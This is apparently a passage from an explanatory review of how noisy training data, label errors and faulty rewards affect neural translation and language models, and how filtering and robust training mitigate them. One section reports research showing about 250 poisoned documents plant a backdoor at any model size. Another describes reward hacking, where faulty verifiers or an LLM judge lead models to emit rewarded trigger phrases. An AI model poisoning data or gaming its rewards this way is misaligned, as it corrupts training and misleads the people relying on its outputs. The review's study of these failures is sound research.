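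The correct answer did even worse when the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, so that a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. It usually remained more likely than the specific wrong answer in the corpus, and Krestnikov notes that the models may simply have become less sure of the arithmetic. A consistent error does not always compete equally with the truth, since another false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, left the correct answer with 55.6%.

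### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Poisoned documents are systematic errors that someone planted on purpose. They can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger corpora harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the effect of poisoned data depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In all of them, 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.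 The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Anthropic cautions that the result applies to simple backdoors that triggered low-stakes behaviours.

Clean data can't dilute these examples because they occur in a context of their own. A phrase table would have the same weakness, because it estimates a phrase's translation probabilities only from occurrences of that phrase. If a phrase occurs 250 times and always has the same wrong translation, that translation gets a probability of 1, however large the rest of the corpus is.

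### Wrong rewards

Random and systematic errors also have different effects in supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from example answers. In translation experiments with Llama-2, unrelated reference translations did little harm, but word-for-word ones taught the model to translate literally.

Reinforcement learning can make systematic errors much worse. In the version that developers use to improve reasoning, a model generates several answers to a question, a program called a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier might accept wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and reject right ones at a rate $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

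$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates, $J$, is 0.5, and right answers still earn more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that when $J$ is above zero, random errors slow training but the model still comes to favour right answers. It predicts that the model learns nothing when $J$ is zero and that wrong answers come to dominate when $J$ is negative. In experiments on programming tasks, the change occurred at the predicted point.

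*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, with some exceptions. When training has a fixed length, slower learning also lowers the final score. In one study it cites, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a maths test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

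*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors may delay learning, stop it early or destroy what the model had learned, depending on the type of error. Gupta and Joshi report that in its arithmetic tasks, accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct verifier, but at 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger word "python". When the verifier rewarded answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that earned the reward only half the time had no such effect. The damage depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and how much reward it gains by doing so.

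The same thing can happen without a deliberately faulty verifier. In another study in the review, a language model serving as the judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. As a result, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became just "Thought Process:".

Supervised training teaches a model to produce an error about as often as it occurs in the data, as Ott and colleagues found for copied source sentences. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded output more common at every step, so a rewarded error that was rare at first can eventually appear in all of the model's outputs. Beam search also makes rare errors common in the output, but without changing the model.

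Some earlier studies found that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked one widely used set of supposedly wrong maths answers and found that at least 16% were right. After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct answers, and about the same as when the reward depended only on the answer's format.

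The Qwen model being trained had produced the wrong answers in the answer keys, so they were not random. It was already prone to those mistakes, and it received rewards more than twice as often when trained with these keys as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens errors the model already tends to make.

Replacing every answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, lowering accuracy to between 6.7% and 27.8% below that of the untrained starting model. This is consistent with the finding that random errors mostly slow learning, because here every answer key was wrong. The model earned rewards only for accidental matches, with no correct rewards to outweigh them.

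Errors by human annotators also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set. They tested five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, so size did not remove the problem. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not reliably help.

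### Which kinds of noise do harm

The table groups the main findings by type of noise. Noise is "recognisable" if something in the context lets the model treat it differently from good data.

| Noise | Random or systematic | Repetition | Recognisable | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens in separate blocks | Random | About 20 passes | Yes | Loss up about 1% at 20% noise |
| A few random tokens inserted into documents | Random | Less than one pass | Only in part | Training sometimes diverged |
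| Biographies of 100 million people | Random | About once or never | No | Useful knowledge down by a factor of 20 |
| The same, with useful text marked | Random | About once or never | Yes | Useful knowledge down by a factor of 2 |
| Biographies of 1,000 people | Random | Very many times | Yes, once learned | None |
| Random wrong answers to maths problems | Random | One error per problem | No | Slight preference for the truth |
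| Wrong answers from one false rule | Systematic | Same rule throughout | No | Usually no preference for the truth |
| Poisoned documents | Systematic | 250 documents | Yes | Similar at every model size |
| Random reward errors | Random | No pattern | No | Mostly slower learning |
| Rewards for a particular word or phrase | Systematic | Whenever it appears | Yes | Learning may stall or collapse |

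A model that can recognise noise can keep gibberish separate from ordinary text, which can protect it. But the same ability can leave it open to poisoning, because it can also learn a poisoned behaviour separately, so correct examples don't counteract it.

Several of these errors would probably mislead a count-based model as well. Counts would favour a false rule that supplied most of the answers and preserve a poisoned phrase that occurred nowhere else. But junk biographies of millions of people would leave the useful entries in a table of counts unchanged, because each person would have separate entries. Of the pretraining results, the harm from junk biographies points most clearly to a weakness specific to neural networks. It supports shared parameters as the explanation more than memorised noise, because the models had learned hardly any of the junk that harmed them.

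## What filtering and robust training reveal about the cause

If memorised outliers cause the harm, preventing a network from memorising them should remove it. Filtering, which deletes bad pairs before training, is a weak test of this because deleting a pair stops the network both from memorising it and from learning a general behaviour from it. Better evidence comes from which pairs a filter most needs to delete, and from what happens when a training method limits how much the network learns from surprising examples.

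### The filtering competitions

From 2018 to 2020, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a yearly competition in filtering. In WMT's *Shared Task* (2018), each team scored every sentence pair in a German-English web crawl of a billion English words for quality. The organisers kept the highest-scoring pairs, up to 10 million or 100 million words, and trained a phrase-based and a neural system on each selection. They ranked the teams by those systems' BLEU scores.

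*Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Chaudhary, Pino and colleagues, 2019) covers the second round, on Nepali and Sinhala, for which clean data is far scarcer. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Koehn, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2020) covers the third, on Pashto and Khmer, whose clean data came mostly from sources such as Bible translations and software messages. Training on the unfiltered crawl gave better results than training on this clean text, so the shortage of relevant data did more harm than the noise.

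Almost all the teams in 2020 started with simple rules. One common rule removed pairs whose two sides overlapped too much, to avoid copy noise. The winners of the first two rounds relied on more elaborate scores. The 2018 winner used translation models in both directions, and the 2019 winner compared sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent a sentence's meaning regardless of its language.

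Herold and colleagues tested one of the strongest methods from each of those rounds. The 2018 method gives each pair a cross-entropy score:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\log p(x)}{J} + \frac{\log p(y)}{I} + \frac{\log p(x \mid y)}{J} + \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{I}\right)$$

Here $J$ and $I$ are the lengths of the source and target sentences. The first two terms come from language models and measure how ordinary each sentence is. The other two come from translation models and measure how well each sentence predicts the other. Suppose a correct but unusual pair has terms of −6, −6, −2 and −2. A mismatched pair of ordinary sentences has terms of −2, −2, −5 and −5. The correct pair scores −4 and the mismatched pair −3.5, so a filter would delete the correct pair first.

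### The worst noise is the easiest to find

Herold and colleagues mixed each type of noise with an equal number of clean German-English pairs and measured how often a filter classified a pair correctly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows their results beside the BLEU points that the neural system lost in the 2018 comparison when the added noise was as large as the clean corpus.

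| Noise | Language identification | Cross-entropy score | Sentence embeddings | BLEU lost in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German on both sides (copy noise) | 97% | 93% | 14% | 24.0 |
| Wrong language in the target | 96% | 87% | 54% | 2.2 |
| Misaligned sentences | 50% | 65% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Target words in random order | 50% | 95% | 62% | 1.1 |

Copies are the most destructive noise and also the easiest to remove, since a program that only identifies languages finds nearly all of them. Misaligned pairs are much harder to find. Even with the best possible cut-off, the embeddings classified only 76% correctly. The embeddings did far worse than guessing on copies, because two identical sentences have the same meaning and so look like a perfect translation.

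Language identification does not measure how unusual a sentence pair is, so its success suggests that most of the avoidable damage comes from a recognisable pattern rather than scattered outliers. But Herold and colleagues did not retrain translation models on the filtered data, so their figures do not show how much quality a filter would restore. The results were also weaker for Khmer, where language identification classified 86% of copied pairs correctly.

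Other evidence fits the memorisation account. Koehn, Chaudhary and colleagues note that Carpuat and colleagues improved a neural system by removing pairs whose two sides differed in meaning. According to the map by Dankers and colleagues, translation models memorise pairs with subtle differences of this kind most easily. However, removing the pairs could also have helped because the network had been learning from them to translate loosely in general.

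For phrase-based systems, even perfect filtering had brought no gain at moderate noise levels, as Goutte and colleagues found.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Loss truncation targets surprising examples directly. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) first train a model on all the data, because losses are uninformative at the start. They then keep a running estimate of the loss distribution and skip every example whose loss falls in the highest fraction $c$.

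Suppose ten sentence pairs have losses of 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 31, 38 and 52, and $c$ is 0.2. The method ignores the two highest, which lowers the average loss from 25.9 to 21.1. The pair with a loss of 52 might be the German sentence about a train matched with *Our office is closed on Sundays*. The pair with a loss of 38 might be *Da liegt der Hund begraben* with its correct translation, *That is the crux of the matter*. The method would ignore the correct pair along with the mismatched one.

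The main objection to all methods that rely on loss is that they can confuse rare valid examples with errors. Loss is high when the model assigns the target a low probability, which happens in both cases.

Kang and Hashimoto tested the method on writing headlines for news articles. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text given to the model, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Loss therefore helped identify headlines with unsupported facts, but far from perfectly.

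They set $c$ to 0.6, well above the share of bad headlines. If their sample was representative, the method skipped valid headlines that made up at least 25% of all headlines, or about 38% of the valid ones. The model had already learned something from the skipped headlines during the first stage.

A quality score based on human ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while an output diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. We would expect this drop in diversity if the model had learned less from unusual headlines, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not test rare cases separately.

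The gain in quality may have a cause other than memorisation. Kang and Hashimoto argue that a model that has learned to add "Thursday" to a headline without evidence must also invent dates for other articles. That would be a general behaviour, learned from many headlines with the same fault.

### Why a high loss fails to identify copies

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, provide a more direct test because they added known errors to a translation corpus. They trained Transformers on a million English-French pairs plus copy noise equal to 10% to 50% of that number. They compared ordinary training with loss truncation, TaiLr and their own method, error norm truncation. The last two work on single tokens, and TaiLr gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

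| Training method | No noise | 10% copies | 20% copies | 50% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 28.6 |
| Loss truncation | 36.5 | 33.2 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TaiLr | 36.6 | 34.3 | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| Error norm truncation | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 32.4 |

Loss truncation recovered only 0.8 of the 7.9 BLEU points lost at the highest noise level, and at 10% and 20% noise it did worse than no treatment. If copies were outliers that the network had to memorise one by one, they should have had high losses and loss truncation should have removed them.

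The earlier calculation for copied sentences suggests why it did not. When 2% of training pairs are copies, only the first token of a copy is hard to predict, and a 20-token copy has a total loss of about 4.1. The likeliest translation of the same length has a loss of 4.5, and a correct translation with one unlikely word (probability 0.1 instead of 0.8) has a loss of 6.6. Once a network has learned to copy, dropping the sentences with the highest loss removes good translations before copies.

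Error norm truncation also considers how the model distributes probability over the other tokens. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $y$ is the training target, the error norm is

$$\sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2}$$

Suppose the model gives the target word a probability of 0.02. If it gives 49 other words the same probability, the norm is 0.99. If it instead gives 0.784 to one other word, as it does at the first word of the translation in the copying example, the norm is at least 1.25. The loss is 3.9 in both cases. The method drops tokens with a high norm, where the model put most of its probability on another word, and keeps those where it spread its probability over many words.

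This may explain its advantage on copies. The first copied token has a high norm, so the method would drop it and the network would not learn to start a copy. The later tokens have low norms and stay in the training data, but they matter little if the network never starts copying. Li and colleagues did not report which tokens the method dropped in this experiment, so this explanation is a conjecture. The method did worse than ordinary training at 10% noise.

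Scrambling the target sentences did much less damage. At the 50% level, the score fell by 1.0 point with ordinary training and by 0.3 with error norm truncation. Li and colleagues did not test misaligned pairs, the random errors for which the memorisation account makes its clearest prediction.

They trained a model to translate from English into eight languages on ordinary data, without adding noise. The average score was 30.1 with ordinary training, 29.9 with loss truncation and 30.6 with the better version of their own method. If surprising tokens in this corpus were doing much harm, these methods undid very little of it.

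### Learning from a small amount of trusted data

A second model can help separate errors from difficult but correct examples. *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection* (Wang, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Chinese question meaning "Where is the bus stop?" paired with the English translation "Where is the bus stop? For bus 81." A translation model would give "81" a low probability, but it would do the same for a "hard but still correct translation".

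They therefore trained one model on noisy data, fine-tuned a copy of it on 5,500 trusted pairs, and compared the two:

$$\text{noise}(x,y) = \log p_{\text{noisy}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{trusted}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose two pairs both have a log probability of −40 under the noisy model. If fine-tuning changes the first to −36 and the second to −45, their noise scores are −4 and 5. The first pair counts as clean because fine-tuning made it more likely, even though both pairs were equally likely under the noisy model.

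Wang and colleagues used these scores to change the training data gradually. At step $t$, the final model trained on examples from the cleanest fraction

$$r_t = 0.5^{\,t/H}$$

with $H$ set to 1.1 million steps and a minimum fraction of 0.2. The model started with all the data, had narrowed to the cleanest half after 1.1 million steps, and reached the cleanest fifth after about 2.6 million. The noisy pairs still contributed early in training.

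The table gives BLEU scores for English-French. The researchers had already removed pairs with identical source and target sentences from the ParaCrawl corpus, leaving about 300 million pairs, so exact copies cannot explain the gains. The cleaner corpus was the standard data from the 2014 translation competition.

| Training | ParaCrawl, news test | ParaCrawl, patent test | Cleaner corpus, news test |
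|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned on trusted pairs | 34.0 | 44.7 | 36.2 |
| From noisy to clean | 35.2 | 46.9 | 36.9 |
| From clean to noisy | 32.6 | 40.9 | not tested |

In the second row, fine-tuning on just 5,500 trusted pairs gained 2.4 points on news and 7.5 on patents. The pairs were news, so adapting to news cannot easily explain the larger gain on patents. The same pairs also gave no gain with the cleaner corpus.

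Such a brief correction is unlikely to have erased errors memorised from 300 million pairs, most of which had nothing in common with the trusted ones. More plausibly, the network had learned general faults from the noisy corpus, such as producing text in the wrong language or adding unrelated material, and a small number of good translations was enough to suppress them. Wang and colleagues did not examine which errors disappeared, so the experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it.

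The effect of training order is harder to interpret. Using the same scores in reverse order, to train from clean to noisy data, gave much worse results. This may be because a network's general behaviour follows whatever it trained on last, or because the network memorised the late errors and forgot the early ones.

### Early stopping and small-loss selection

Early stopping ends training when results on a separate set of examples stop improving. It should prevent memorisation because networks usually learn common patterns before random exceptions. It worked well for BERT in Tänzer and colleagues' named-entity experiments.

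Khayrallah and Koehn used early stopping, but even a small share of pairs whose target side copied the source still badly damaged their neural translation system. Early stopping may have limited the harm from misaligned pairs, but it may not have been necessary, because the models of Dankers and colleagues failed to learn grossly misaligned pairs even in very long training.

Small-loss selection uses the same order of learning to choose examples during training. It trains mainly on examples with a low loss, which are assumed to be correct. In a version called Co-Teaching, two networks select examples for each other, so each is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

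Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, tested these methods on text classification with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Small-loss selection barely separated right labels from wrong ones. When 20% of the labels were wrong, 80% to 82% of the selected examples were correctly labelled, about the same as in a random sample. When 40% were wrong, the figure was 59% to 61%. The method also discarded 4% to 32% of the correctly labelled examples.

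These results are surprisingly poor, given that the same paper found that the model fitted correct labels before wrong ones. They may be partly due to how Yuan and colleagues set up the older method, which they were comparing with their own.

Co-Teaching improved accuracy in most of the tests with artificial errors, usually slightly. On three datasets with real errors, it did worse than ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 49.8% to 46.5% on Hausa text and by less than one point on the other two. Real errors, such as those in *NoiseBench*, often resemble correct examples, which would make them harder to identify by their loss.

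Yuan and colleagues' method detects wrong labels by training two small sets of additional parameters. It encourages one set to learn early, when the model mostly fits correct labels, and the other to learn late, when it fits the wrong ones. The method treats a label as correct if the first set predicts it better than the second. With 40% random errors in a film-review dataset, this method raised accuracy from 64.6% to 95.8%, close to the 97.0% reached with clean labels. Preventing a model from fitting wrong labels can therefore remove nearly all the harm in classification. But part of the gain came from outside knowledge, because the method also used GPT-4o, a stronger language model, to help train the detector and to relabel suspicious examples.

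### What removal costs, and the alternatives

Discarding suspicious examples can lower accuracy, because their texts can still be useful with better labels. When Yuan and colleagues left out the relabelled examples on a question-classification dataset, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.3% with 40% random errors, and from 97.4% to 91.5% when mislabelled examples from a given class always received the same wrong label.

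It is less clear how much filtering harms performance on rare examples. Feldman and Zhang came closest to measuring this with their image-removal experiment, but they selected images by influence rather than loss. Dankers and colleagues found that removing highly memorised translation pairs did the most harm.

A result from Li and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they removed 60% of the sentences from a translation corpus, removing those with the highest loss gave a score about 1.6 BLEU higher than removing sentences at random. The high-loss sentences were thus less useful than average. Both findings can be true if the highest losses belong largely to gross errors that networks never learn, while the memorised pairs are unusual ones that they do learn. The average BLEU score could also rise even if the model translated rare words worse, because such words make up little of a test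 set.

*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) responds to the objection by requiring two models to agree. One model trains on all the data and the other on a growing set of trusted examples. In the later stage, an example joins the trusted set only if both models predict its given label. The researchers keep the other examples but blend their labels with a model's predictions. On image and text classification, this reduced the share of wrong labels by only about 25% on average. Requiring agreement also does not protect a rare example if neither model can predict its label.

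Another response is to reduce the influence of doubtful examples. Wang, Li and colleagues, in ChronoSelect, distinguish "boundary" images, on which the model improves but gives inconsistent answers, from images that are probably mislabelled. They keep the boundary images but train on them with a softer loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the given label:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad q = 0.7$$

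With cross-entropy, a training example raises its target's logit with a strength of $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the target. With this loss, the strength is $p_y^{\,q}(1-p_y)$. Switching from cross-entropy to this loss reduces the strength only from 0.50 to 0.31 for a target with a probability of 0.5, but from 0.999 to 0.008 for one with a probability of 0.001. Examples with moderate probabilities can therefore still affect training, while those with probabilities near zero have hardly any effect, even if they are correct.

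A translation system trained this way might therefore never learn that *Da liegt der Hund begraben* is not about a dog. Researchers could check this by repeating Koehn and Knowles's test on words that occur only once in training, with and without the softer loss.
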